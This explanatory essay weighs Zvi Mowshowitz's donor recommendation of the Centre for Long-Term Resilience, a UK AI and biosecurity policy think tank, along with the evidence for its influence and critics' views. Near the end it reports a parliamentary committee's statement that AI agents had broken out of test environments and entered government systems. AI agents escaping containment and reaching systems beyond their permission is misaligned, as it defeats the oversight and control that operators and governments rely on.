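# Zvi Mowshowitz's case for funding the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

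## The think tank, the donor guide and the fund behind it

In November 2024 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, his guide for donors. CLTR is a British think tank that advises government on extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and biology. Mowshowitz gave the recommendation medium confidence, the middle of his three grades, and reduced it to low in the 2025 edition.

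The entry on CLTR is only a few short paragraphs. To weigh it, a donor has to know what CLTR does and how Mowshowitz came to judge its work.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR defines "extreme risks" on its *About* page as high-impact threats with global reach. Its examples include pandemics (natural or engineered with AI), the handover of important decisions to AI systems, and major accidents where AI helps to run critical infrastructure. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also meet the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them.

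CLTR started out as Alpenglow. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, still records that name, and the company's legal title is still *Alpenglow Group Limited*. Its entry at Companies House, the UK's official register of companies, shows Angus Mercer as a director from 11 November 2019 and Sophie Dannreuther from December 2020. Mercer is the founder and chief executive. CLTR's profile *Angus Mercer* says he trained as a lawyer and had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, then the ministry for overseas aid, where he also wrote speeches in the Secretary of State's office. Before that he helped to manage a public affairs consultancy. His background is more in how ministries take in advice than in AI or biology.

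For its first two years CLTR consisted of its two founders. In December 2021 it named Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, as head of AI policy and Gabriella Overödder as operations manager, and said it meant to have six people by the following summer (*CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*). When Founders Pledge profiled CLTR in 2023, the team had nine members and planned to reach fifteen by 2025 (*Centre for Long-Term Resilience*). Between late April and early October 2026, CLTR advertised seven salaried posts on its *News* page. Six were in operations, communications or fundraising and partnerships, and the seventh was for someone to manage a biosecurity fellowship, which is unusual hiring for a small think tank. By then CLTR was also looking for a part-time product manager for its Loss of Control Observatory, a project whose name refers to AI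 systems escaping human direction.

Founders Pledge lists three areas of work for the Centre: extreme AI risks, extreme biological risks, and the government's own capacity to manage risk. The third covers how a state identifies and assesses dangers of any kind and decides who is responsible for dealing with them.

CLTR's premise is that politicians and officials focus on whatever is urgent, so slow or unlikely dangers get too little attention. It offers government "extra hands", meaning people who know the subject and can turn research into steps a department could take. It calls itself independent and non-partisan. Its stated influences include academic work on global catastrophes, risk management in private companies, and some ideas from effective altruism, chiefly that one should work on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. CLTR mostly talks to one government, but it claims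 a global mission because it argues that Britain can test policies that other countries then copy.

The *Our Work* page of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) lists activities for March to May 2024 that give a fair idea of its daily work. CLTR wrote a brief for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on how developers of the most advanced AI models should govern risk, and continued to advise the department's policy teams on regulation. It sent the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks. It gave written evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on the use of AI in government, and oral evidence to a House of Lords committee studying engineering biology. Staff joined a roundtable with the Secretary of State before the AI summit in Seoul. They also briefed representatives of the Labour Party,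 then in opposition, on a "three lines" structure for managing government risk. Under this structure, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team oversees them, and auditors check both.

CLTR did less of its work in public. It published reports on AI and disinformation and on the misuse of AI tools for biology, and placed an opinion piece in the *New Statesman* and a letter in the *Financial Times*. It also answers government consultations. The EA Forum's page *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* says it also "red-teams" policy decisions, which means looking for their weak points, and helps to place outside experts in government posts.

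Outsiders can read CLTR's reports, but its comments on a Cabinet Office draft are harder to trace, because any that officials accept become part of the government's text. A donor who wants to judge CLTR therefore has to rely heavily on people who saw the work firsthand.

### The fund and its S-process

Mowshowitz writes a newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, full time, supported by anonymous donors. He came to advise other donors by serving as a "recommender" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2021 and 2024, and the post grew out of his 2024 work.

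The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their assessment, and wealthy donors then pay the grants. SFF says it began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money for this purpose from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped devise how it allocates money. Tallinn was the only funder in the 2024 round.

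SFF calls the method the S-process, the S standing for "simulation". According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for each application, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders revise these functions as they discuss the applications. Software then calculates how each recommender would spend a given sum.

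A small invented case shows the logic. Suppose that a recommender is considering a research group and a policy institute, and scores each successive $100,000 like this:

| | Research group | Policy institute |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Third $100,000 | 2 | 4 |

The software gives each $100,000 block to whichever organization has the higher next score. With a budget of $300,000, the first block goes to the research group (10 against 8), the second to the institute (8 against 6) and the third to the research group (6 against 5). The research group ends with $200,000 and the institute with $100,000. If the budget rises to $500,000, both extra blocks go to the institute, at scores of 5 and 4, because a third block for the research group would score only 2. The institute then receives $300,000 and the research group still receives $200,000, even though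 the recommender preferred the research group for the first dollar.

The size of an SFF grant is a poor guide to how highly anyone ranked the applicant. A large grant can mean that the recommenders admired the organisation, or that they thought it could keep making good use of more money, as larger organisations with more staff to pay often can.

The funder scores recommenders much as they score applicants, by how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. These scores determine how much each recommender's judgement affects the result. In 2024 SFF also added an artificial recommender, the "synthetic mean", whose schedules were the simple average of everybody else's. If one person scored the research group's first block at 10 and another scored it at 2, the average would be 6, and an institute that both scored at 8 would come first. Tallinn could make some final adjustments before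 he paid.

The 2024 round had twelve recommenders in three panels, which SFF calls tracks. The Main Track, with six recommenders, was the ordinary process of earlier years under a new name, as SFF's *Application Announcement* explained. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, with three recommenders each, were new that year. SFF's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information* describes them as separate groups that concentrate on the value in their track's name. All three panels could consider any application that had already won one of SFF's early "speculation grants". The Main Track recommended $11.78 million, the Freedom Track $3.29 million and the Fairness Track $2.26 million.

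Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track. Nearly all the money that SFF recommended for CLTR came from the Main Track, and less than one per cent from his, so his entry on CLTR doesn't explain SFF's grant. The small Freedom Track sum doesn't show what Mowshowitz himself thought CLTR should get either, because SFF published one figure per track, not one per recommender. He also says that he graded organisations in the post for donors outside SFF, and that the right choices for them can differ from the right choices for SFF. For example, he thought organisations that pass donations on to others were clearly wrong for SFF but reasonable for a small donor with no time for research.

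### How the post grades organisations

In 2021 Mowshowitz saw few great funding opportunities. Three years later he found "an embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality, and nearly all from organisations that wanted to expand. He wrote the post to share what he had learned with people who had money to give but did not know where to give it.

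Mowshowitz grouped the organisations by cause instead of ranking them precisely. He placed each organisation that works on several causes under the one he thought was its main concern, so CLTR appears under AI policy and diplomacy even though it also works on biology. Each entry opens with the organisation's focus, its leader, a rating for "funding needed" and a confidence level. He included the leader's name partly to prevent mix-ups, since many of the organisations have names that are easy to confuse.

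Mowshowitz rated "funding needed" as low, medium or high. Low means that less than about $250,000 could probably meet the whole need, and medium covers needs from there up to about $2 million. He rated CLTR high, meaning that it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He gave that rating only to organisations that he felt sure could absorb more money as they grew, though he warned that some might already have raised it and that all the figures would soon be out of date.

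The confidence levels are defined more loosely. High confidence means that Mowshowitz had enough information to be sure that an organisation was "at least a good pick". Medium and low share a single definition, with no line drawn between them: he is less confident that the choice is wise, and the donor should think harder about doing some research. He says his lack of confidence will often be purely a matter of lack of time, so the scale reflects both the merit of the organisation and how much he had managed to find out about it. Readers can tell which of these explains a grade only from the text of the entry.

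"Low confidence is still high praise," Mowshowitz writes, so a low grade is not a warning. His selectivity supports this, since most SFF applicants got no entry in his guide even though they had already passed a round of selection before he saw them.

Mowshowitz says he could not seriously investigate every application that looked promising, even though he worked well over the required hours. He relied on rules of thumb, and he asks readers to assume that he gave an organisation less attention than a large donation warrants unless he already knew it from elsewhere. He advises anyone giving a substantial sum to do a matching amount of research. He advises small donors to check only as much as is worth their time, especially if feeling obliged to check might stop them from giving at all.

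Mowshowitz had just taken part in the S-process, which allocates money according to the value of the next dollar, but he tells donors to resist thinking purely in those terms because it rewards organisations for putting their best work at risk. A charity that lets its core programme run short will seem to need the next dollar more urgently than one that protects its core programme and asks for money only for extras. He also advises donors to give some credit for past achievements, so that good organisations don't have to prove themselves again every year.

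His second worry is adverse selection. He argues that if an organisation's merits are obvious, somebody has probably funded it already, and the well-known options that still need money are the ones other donors chose not to fund. So he thinks the best gifts come from donors with local knowledge of good work that others haven't noticed. A think tank with a public record and an established place in the SFF rounds is far from that ideal.

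### "CLTR at Founders Pledge"

The entry is headed "CLTR at Founders Pledge", but the two are separate organisations. Founders Pledge is a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to commit part of their wealth to good causes and advises them on where to give it. In the post's comments, one reader questioned the heading and suggested that Founders Pledge had recommended CLTR but had no other connection to it.

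The reader was nearly right, since Founders Pledge had recommended CLTR for its record with the British government, in a profile that the EA Forum dates to August 2023. But Founders Pledge also receives SFF money meant for CLTR. Each row in SFF's list of grants for 2024 gives the organisation that SFF wants to support and the "receiving charity" that takes the money. For CLTR, the receiving charity is Founders Pledge, Inc., and the stated purpose is general support of CLTR. Such arrangements are common in the list. The grant for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, went to the charity Rethink Priorities, for example. The heading in the post most likely comes from the payment details.

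Founders Pledge does not run CLTR or speak for it. Its profile is a separate assessment of CLTR, made a year before Mowshowitz wrote his. Its name in the grant list shows only where the money was to go. The arrangement was still in place in SFF's 2026 round, with Founders Pledge, Ltd. as the recipient.

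## Mowshowitz's argument and why his confidence fell

Mowshowitz's case for CLTR rests on his view of what is worth funding. In 2024 he was mainly interested in groups that help keep AI from killing everyone. He set aside charities that train talent or support other charities, because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other donors to fund the others. Among groups doing direct work, he highly valued those that influence the AI policies of governments or AI companies "in the right ways". CLTR, a think tank that advises British ministries on AI, meets this criterion if its advice is good and the ministries take it.

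He also thought Britain was a promising place for such work because its government had shown some willingness to direct its AI regulation towards frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. The claim is modest, and he mentions no law and gives no examples.

Mowshowitz concedes that it is hard to know how much of that shift to credit to any one source, and hard to measure what effect there has been, or might be, on final policy. From this alone, a donor would know only that British policy moved in a good direction while CLTR was advising on it. To connect CLTR with the shift, he relies on testimony from people who knew the British government or had looked into CLTR and thought well of its work.

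His one concern was that CLTR needed a lot of money, and many of the policy groups competing for the same donations had "very strong cases". He still said CLTR looked "clearly like a solid choice". He did not estimate what a donation would achieve or compare CLTR with a particular rival, so the recommendation depends heavily on how good the testimony is.

### Why he relies on testimony

Mowshowitz opens his AI policy category by saying that "most think tanks on most topics are mostly wasted", even for donors who share their aims. He finds it very hard to tell which groups are effective, because a small one can achieve a lot if it knows whom to approach and a large one can achieve very little. So he prefers people with a record of building connections and using them to "cause real movement". In his entry on the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works largely through the United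 Nations, he similarly complains that useful diplomacy and mere talk can look the same for a long time.

If most think tanks achieve little, a donor should start out doubtful about any one of them, and good references should change the donor's mind only if ineffective think tanks rarely get them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 think tanks in 100 are effective and that insiders praise 18 of them. If insiders also praise half of the 80 ineffective ones, 58 think tanks have good references and only 18 of those, about 31 per cent, are effective. If insiders praise only 8 of the ineffective ones, the share rises to about 69 per cent. The value of a good reference therefore depends on how freely the referees give praise, which depends on who they are and how they came to be asked.

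### The people who vouched for CLTR

Mowshowitz names Toby Ord, Logan Graham and Nitarshan Rajkumar as people who endorsed CLTR's influence. He doesn't quote them or say which policies they had in mind.

Ord is an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Dr Toby Ord* lists him as a senior researcher there and a board member of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In June 2021 Ord, Mercer and colleagues published *Future Proof* (2021), a report that set out steps for the British government to take against extreme risks over the following twelve months. Ord is listed first of its eleven authors, followed by CLTR's two founders, and the others include Jess Whittlestone, whom CLTR hired later that year. The following February Ord wrote a second paper, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022),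 with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, CLTR's chief executive. CLTR's website also carries an article by Dannreuther and Ord, who is listed as a guest author.

So when Ord vouches for CLTR's influence, he is partly vouching for the influence of proposals he helped write. Unlike most referees, he has seen the team at work, and he may well know what officials did with the proposals. But his endorsement comes from a colleague, so a donor should give it less weight.

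Judging by their job titles, Graham's and Rajkumar's endorsements seem more useful. Mowshowitz describes Graham as a former special adviser to the Prime Minister, a political appointment close to the centre of power, and Rajkumar as a senior policy adviser. People in such posts receive advice from many outside groups and can see which of it their colleagues use. But an official loses nothing by praising a group that offers free expert help, and may find the help valuable without changing a decision because of it. Mowshowitz also writes that CLTR "have endorsements", which suggests that CLTR supplied them. If it did, it probably chose people who would praise it.

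The unnamed source does not have that problem, because Mowshowitz chose the person himself. He contacted someone he trusted who had experience in the UK government. The source turned out to be "a fan" and pointed to some good things that CLTR had helped with. This is probably the best evidence in the entry, because the source was someone Mowshowitz considered reliable and could cite particular cases. But Mowshowitz doesn't describe those cases, and readers can't tell whether the source had worked with CLTR or belonged to the same circle as Ord, so they have to trust his judgement of the person.

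Finally, he reports a general consensus that CLTR does good work, and says that those who investigated it were impressed. He doesn't name them, but they were most likely other recommenders in the SFF round, who confer as they score. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments, and weaker still if they had read the same endorsements.

After his first SFF round, Mowshowitz wrote in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that he feared effective altruism was becoming an "insider-biased system", as well as a political one in which people chase measures of success instead of success itself. His concern implies that praise from Ord or anyone else inside the movement needs a check from outside. Mowshowitz's call to the government source looks like an attempt at one.

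Together, the references make it likely that CLTR is competent and that people in government found it useful, but they are much weaker evidence that British policy would have been worse without it.

### What earned a higher grade in 2024

Other entries in the same category show what would have raised Mowshowitz's confidence. He gave high confidence to the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. He credited it with two things that anyone can look up: a key role in the progress of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction that many leading AI researchers signed.

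Mowshowitz also had high confidence in The Future Society, which works on AI governance in several countries. Its case is closer to CLTR's because both rest on testimony. He had "seen credible sources" who said that the group did good work and had substantially helped to make the European Union's AI Act cover the most capable general models at all. He thought the Act was a poor law that could easily have been far worse. He reported no comparably specific achievement for CLTR, although his government source may have described one in private. The Future Society was also asking for less money, with its funding needed rated medium and CLTR's rated high.

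Mowshowitz sometimes gave high grades based on personal knowledge too. He had known Simeon Campos, who then led the European policy group Safer AI, for some time and knew directly about some of his behind-the-scenes work. He cited private reasons for his confidence in the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group with good access to Republicans, despite "strong disagreements" with some of what its chief economist had written.

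The closest match to CLTR was the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which writes papers for government officials and meets with them. It had the same two ratings, high for funding needed and medium for confidence. Mowshowitz respected its leader, Peter Wildeford, and thought its connections were solid, but he had verified its impact less firmly than that of similar groups with high grades. He still said that IAPS clearly deserved funding "in a sane world". CLTR's medium grade fits the same pattern, since he had heard good things about it but had not been able to confirm how much difference its work made.

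### The same praise and a lower grade in 2025

A year later, Mowshowitz repeated his praise of CLTR almost word for word in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). The same three people endorse it, the same source is a fan, and the investigators are still impressed. But he now lists his confidence as low and no longer calls CLTR a solid choice.

He attributes the lower grade to four worries: CLTR's policy requests may be too moderate, the organisation may be too large, the British government has changed, and Britain may have little effect elsewhere.

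The praise could stay because none of these doubts is about the quality of CLTR's work. If CLTR's requests are too moderate, the government could accept all of them and still leave most of the danger in place. A less receptive government would accept fewer of them. If other countries ignore Britain, even complete success in London would protect few people from an AI system built in California or China. A large budget means that whatever CLTR achieves costs more. The referees vouched for CLTR's influence on the British government, and they could all be right even if Mowshowitz was also right to doubt how much that influence was worth.

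Mowshowitz worries about moderation but concedes that it "might be an advantage for others", presumably meaning other donors, who may want modest proposals that a government will adopt. He also doesn't count moderation against every group. The Foundation for American Innovation kept its high grade in 2025 even though it had taken on Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz calls perhaps the most important opponent of SB 1047. He valued the foundation because it could appeal to Republicans on their own terms, which few other groups could do. He seems to accept milder positions when they bring access that he can't get elsewhere, and by 2025 he was less sure that access to the British government justified them.

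Mowshowitz mentions his worry about CLTR's size only briefly, but his closing advice makes it fairly clear that he means its budget. He says donors should go ahead if they accept the idea of lobbying through Britain and "are fine with a large budget". The worry also fits his view that big think tanks can be largely a waste. CLTR was well funded by the standards of small policy groups. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million more from other donors, according to its grant page *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

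Labour took office in July 2024, four months before the first edition of the guide, so the change of government was not new in 2025. *The security blind spot*, an October 2024 report by the think tank IPPR, already discusses the new government's reviews of defence and national resilience. The 2024 entry also mentioned CLTR's high funding needs. Mowshowitz could have learned how Labour treated AI policy from its first full year in office, but he mentions nothing that it did. He also cites no particular proposal that struck him as too timid, and no event that reduced Britain's standing.

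Britain's influence abroad was open to dispute long before the downgrade. In recommending the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), Founders Pledge had pointed to Britain's permanent seat on the UN Security Council, its alliance with the United States, the London offices of leading AI companies and the government's plan to host a global summit on AI safety in 2023. CLTR likewise believes that Britain can play an "outsized role", partly by bringing other countries together. These are reasons to expect other governments to listen to Britain, but they don't show that those governments will copy it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues more cautiously that Britain can use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to lead on global guardrails against loss of control over AI, but that it needs the United States and China on board. On that view, CLTR's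 work could matter abroad, but only through decisions that Britain does not control.

The four worries therefore seem mostly to reflect a changed judgement about facts that were available in 2024. The competition for funding, however, had clearly changed. Mowshowitz found even more good applications in the 2025 SFF round than the year before, and many applicants were growing faster than the fund could support. He also regraded several other organisations in CLTR's policy category.

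| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | Reason he gave in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | Medium | Low | Moderate asks, size, change of government, Britain's reach |
| IAPS | Medium | High | A "shifting landscape" and work he had seen himself |
| AI Standards Lab | Medium | High | Now sure it is a good pick for donors who want to fund standards |
| Safer AI | High | Low | Its leader was leaving |
| Safe AI Forum | Medium | Low | None |
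| Simon Institute | Medium | Low | None explicitly |

The sharpest contrast is with IAPS, which had the same grades as CLTR in 2024 for much the same reasons. Over the next year, Mowshowitz read Wildeford's public writing and found it helpful in his own work, so he no longer had to depend on what others told him. He reports no such contact with CLTR. He also became more confident in the Center for AI Safety, partly because of non-public information. He wrote that without the center "the counterfactual policy world is a lot worse", and he has never made a similar claim about CLTR.

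Out-of-date information may also have contributed to CLTR's lower grade. In the 2025 edition, Mowshowitz says that his confidence drops somewhat, for this reason alone, when he last investigated an organisation in 2024 and has heard nothing since. He describes no new enquiries about CLTR. The same rule would explain why the Safe AI Forum, which runs international conferences on AI safety, fell from medium to low although its entry hardly changed. However, he doesn't list it among his reasons for CLTR, and the four he lists would justify a lower grade without it.

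CLTR still kept its place in the guide. Mowshowitz set a higher bar for inclusion in 2025 and silently left out any organisation he thought a poor choice for further donations even within its own field. The low grade gives donors little reason to avoid CLTR if they want to influence AI policy through Britain and don't mind moderate proposals or a large budget.

On 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had not had time to update the guide that season. The 2025 edition is therefore the latest, and its praise of CLTR still rests on enquiries he made in 2024.

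## Whether CLTR has changed government policy

Mowshowitz praises CLTR's influence in Britain without naming a policy that CLTR changed. Founders Pledge named some in its 2023 profile. It cited the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, which mentions AI as a potential extreme risk and proposes safety measures, and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. It also said that CLTR had helped to lengthen the horizon of the National Security Risk Assessment from two years to five, and had contributed to a new exercise for spotting slower, "chronic" risks.

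This looks like an impressive record for an organisation that had only two people until late 2021. CLTR's supporters can also point to the timing. *Future Proof*, the June 2021 report by Toby Ord, CLTR's founders and others, made costed recommendations on risk management, AI, biosecurity and research, and within about two years the government had taken steps in the first three areas. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. A year later CLTR introduced its 2023 annual report with a short post, copied on Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* page. In the post, CLTR called 2023 "pivotal" and described Britain as a world leader in AI safety with an ambitious biosecurity strategy, but it did not claim to have caused either.

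It is harder to establish how many of these changes would have happened without CLTR than to establish that they happened.

### The defence and biosecurity strategies

Founders Pledge says that the Ministry of Defence adopted many of CLTR's recommendations, and links to CLTR's own article about the strategy as evidence. For its claim that the Biological Security Strategy included CLTR's recommendations, it links to CLTR's own response to that strategy. It also says that CLTR helped the Cabinet Office prepare the new strategy, and links to the government's call for evidence, a public invitation to send in views.

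Founders Pledge goes further at one point and says the biosecurity strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". That suggests much closer involvement than answering a consultation. But Founders Pledge quotes no officials and doesn't explain how it checked any of the results. It may have spoken to people in government and kept the conversations private, as evaluators often do, but readers can't tell from the profile whether it did.

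CLTR's own account is still some evidence, because CLTR knows what it proposed, and the officials whose goodwill it needs would notice if it exaggerated. But a think tank that compares its proposals with a finished strategy will find both ideas it gave officials and ideas they already had, and it can honestly describe both as "adopted". An earlier draft without the disputed passage would help to tell them apart, as would an official willing to say on the record where the passage came from.

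### A longer horizon for the risk assessment

The change to the National Security Risk Assessment is a good case to follow in detail, because more of its history is public.

The assessment is a classified list of the hazards and threats that could seriously harm the whole country. The government produces it every two years, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and judge how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Departments and local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, then use the results to plan.

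The time horizon matters because likelihood depends on it. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance over two years and nearly 10 per cent over five. The difference is larger for dangers that are still developing. If a new technology will make some kind of attack possible in three years, a two-year assessment can leave it out altogether. Anyone worried about AI or engineered pandemics would therefore want the longer horizon, and it is natural that CLTR welcomed it.

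But the government had begun looking for changes before *Future Proof* came out. In January 2021, five months before the report, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review how it produced the assessment. The resulting *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* looked at the 2019 method, including how officials designed their scenarios and dealt with risks that affect one another. At that time the National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, covered only the next two years.

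Parliament was interested too. One witness before a UK parliamentary committee called for a "comprehensive resilience framework" that would weigh the country's ability to reduce a risk as well as the risk itself. Lord Clement-Jones then asked another witness, Dr Blagden, about his 2018 paper, *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, sent its own long submission when the government consulted on a national resilience strategy.

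British officials had also used a five-year horizon before. From 2010, the government based its five-yearly security strategies on a public assessment of the same name, which was meant to rank the risks of the coming five years. This makes it easier to believe that officials could have moved from two years to five without a think tank.

Some of the apparent support for CLTR's ideas also came from people close to CLTR. In their 2022 paper on the resilience strategy, Ord and colleagues recommended *Future Proof* to the government for its "costed, actionable recommendations", but Ord and Mercer had worked on both documents.

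Several explanations fit this history. CLTR may have persuaded officials who would otherwise have kept the two-year horizon. The Academy's review, the parliamentary witnesses or the experience of Covid may have settled the matter before anyone in the Cabinet Office read CLTR's proposals. Or officials may have wanted reform in general, and CLTR helped them reach a particular version of it sooner. The Founders Pledge profile does not say what CLTR proposed on the horizon, or when, so it cannot be used to choose between these explanations.

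Suppose, for illustration, that the change had a 70 per cent chance of happening without CLTR and an 85 per cent chance with it. CLTR would then deserve credit for 15 percentage points, which might well be worth paying for but is much less than credit for the whole reform. Founders Pledge's statement that CLTR "contributed to" the change would be true whether CLTR added 15 points or one. The Academy and the parliamentary witnesses could also say that they contributed.

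The evidence on chronic risks is a little better. The UK government says on its page for *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* that it now looks at acute and chronic risks separately, and it counts AI among the chronic ones, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes the new exercise as a companion to the National Risk Register. CLTR gives a specific account of its work, listing six commentaries for the Cabinet Office in spring 2024. The government had already decided to do the analysis by then, so the commentaries can't explain why it exists, though they could have improved what officials wrote about AI or biology.

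### The turn to frontier AI

The summit and the institute were bigger changes than any of these, and Mowshowitz seems to have had them in mind when he called Britain promising. They are also the hardest to connect to CLTR. Founders Pledge, writing before the summit, does not list it among CLTR's results and says the Prime Minister confirmed it after a discussion with the US President. By then ChatGPT had been out for half a year and many leading AI researchers had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Many others besides CLTR were telling ministers to take the risk seriously.

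| Claimed result | Evidence for CLTR's part | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Defence AI strategy, 2022 | CLTR's own article, cited by Founders Pledge | Stated by CLTR |
| Biological Security Strategy, 2023 | CLTR's own response, cited by Founders Pledge | Stated by CLTR |
| Five-year risk horizon | Founders Pledge's word, with no account of what CLTR proposed | Consistent with its advice |
| Chronic risks analysis | CLTR's record of six commentaries on drafts | Stated by CLTR, in some detail |
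| Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute | Timing and subject | Consistent with its advice |

No result gets the top grade, "documented by government", because neither CLTR nor Founders Pledge cites a government source for CLTR's part in any of them. This is weak evidence against CLTR, since departments rarely credit outside advisers. But donors still have to decide whose word to take, much as Mowshowitz did.

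### What a critic found in the reports

Michael Dickens, a donor who planned to give away $40,000 that year, tried to get round this problem by reading CLTR's reports. He published the result in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, in the same month as Mowshowitz's guide. Dickens compared 28 organisations and put CLTR among the five he would not fund.

Mowshowitz judged that about half of CLTR's work concerned AI and that most of its AI publications had little or nothing to do with existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He skimmed a few of them and concluded, with 75 per cent confidence, that they were "not good".

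Dickens liked *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* best. He agreed with CLTR about the flaws in how AI companies manage risk, and thought its proposed changes would do some good. But CLTR recommended best practice from other industries, which he considered far too weak for a technology that might kill everyone. CLTR also seemed to rely on companies to comply voluntarily. It wanted specialist risk advisers to challenge a company's plans but leave the final decision to the business. Dickens wanted the advisers to have a veto, so that a chief executive could not release a dangerous model over their objections.

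Dickens was harsher about CLTR's response to the government paper *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. CLTR mainly proposed that regulation should be coherent and efficient, that regulators should have enough expertise, that someone should look for gaps, and that the system should adapt as AI improves. Dickens complained that nobody would argue for the opposite. He also disliked CLTR's statement that general-purpose systems might need "some form of regulation" in future, because he thought they already urgently needed strict regulation. He found no argument in the response that could persuade an unconcerned official to worry about AI.

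Part of this criticism is weaker because the government published its paper in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Telling officials then that foundation models might need their own rules was less bland than it looked to a reader in late 2024. The complaint about missing arguments still applies, and if anything it mattered more in 2022, when fewer officials had thought about the subject.

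The same criticisms appear in *If I have some money, whom should I donate it to*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One user had listed CLTR among several groups they were excited to see funded. A prospective donor, almost certainly Dickens, asked why. The donor called a CLTR report on disinformation "essentially useless" for preventing existential risk. The donor also thought CLTR's response to the pro-innovation paper was too vague to have any effect, but would otherwise do harm because speeding up AI innovation increases the danger.

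The argument about harm is the weakest of these. "Pro-innovation" was the government's phrase, and a group responding to a consultation has to address the topic the government has set. Most of the proposals Dickens lists would make regulators more capable, which seems unlikely to speed up AI.

The reply is more informative than the criticism, because the user who had recommended CLTR admitted to not being directly familiar with its work and said that the excitement was "deference-based". The same was mostly true of two other groups on the list. Deferring to people who know more is often sensible, but it can let a reputation grow without anyone adding to the evidence. The consensus that Mowshowitz reported has the same weakness.

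Dickens mostly admits the limits of his method. He spent an hour or two on each organisation and said he was not qualified to evaluate AI policy groups. He looked only at reports, because they were easier to assess than meetings with policymakers. For a think tank that does much of its work in private, that leaves out a large part of what donors pay for. He argues that poor public work gives him no reason to trust the private work. This is a reasonable starting point, though a memo to one team in a ministry can be far more specific than a public response that must be acceptable to many different readers. Still, any ineffective think tank could also say that its best work is confidential.

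### The argument over moderate requests

Dickens considered the more charitable explanation that CLTR was trying to build influence by writing long, serious reports that no one could reasonably disagree with. But he thought this approach was deceptive, and he expected it to work less well than making proposals that officials could act on. In his view, people who build up political capital tend to keep saving it and never use it for anything that matters.

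One commenter replied that Dickens had picked only the cases that went badly. The commenter argued that Abraham Lincoln could help end slavery because he had first won power inside a government that permitted it, and that academic opinion often changes because dissenters get their doctorates and then use their standing. Dickens answered that this had moved him "toward greater uncertainty".

The argument for CLTR's moderation is that ministries can ignore a think tank whenever they like, and are more likely to keep inviting one whose proposals they could imagine adopting. Officials who have taken its advice on small matters may also call it first when a large one comes up. But this access justifies a donation only if CLTR eventually uses it to get a decision that a ministry would not have made anyway. The five claimed results don't clearly show that it has.

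How much a donor minds also depends on how soon they expect advanced AI and how dangerous they think it will be. Dickens thinks it could arrive soon and could well be fatal, and on those assumptions a crude law now is better than a careful one that comes too late. Someone who expects slower progress or less danger has good reason to prefer a group that helps officials get the details right.

### Britain since the change of government

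More than two years after Labour took office, Britain still has no dedicated AI law. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps, including statutory powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop. The committee warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks, and said that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

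This list gives some support to Mowshowitz's worry about moderation. Three years after Bletchley, the British state lacks most of the powers it would need to make an AI company act on a dangerous model. CLTR is hardly to blame for that, since stronger campaigners didn't get a law passed either. But whatever CLTR and others achieved in 2023 has yet to become binding rules.

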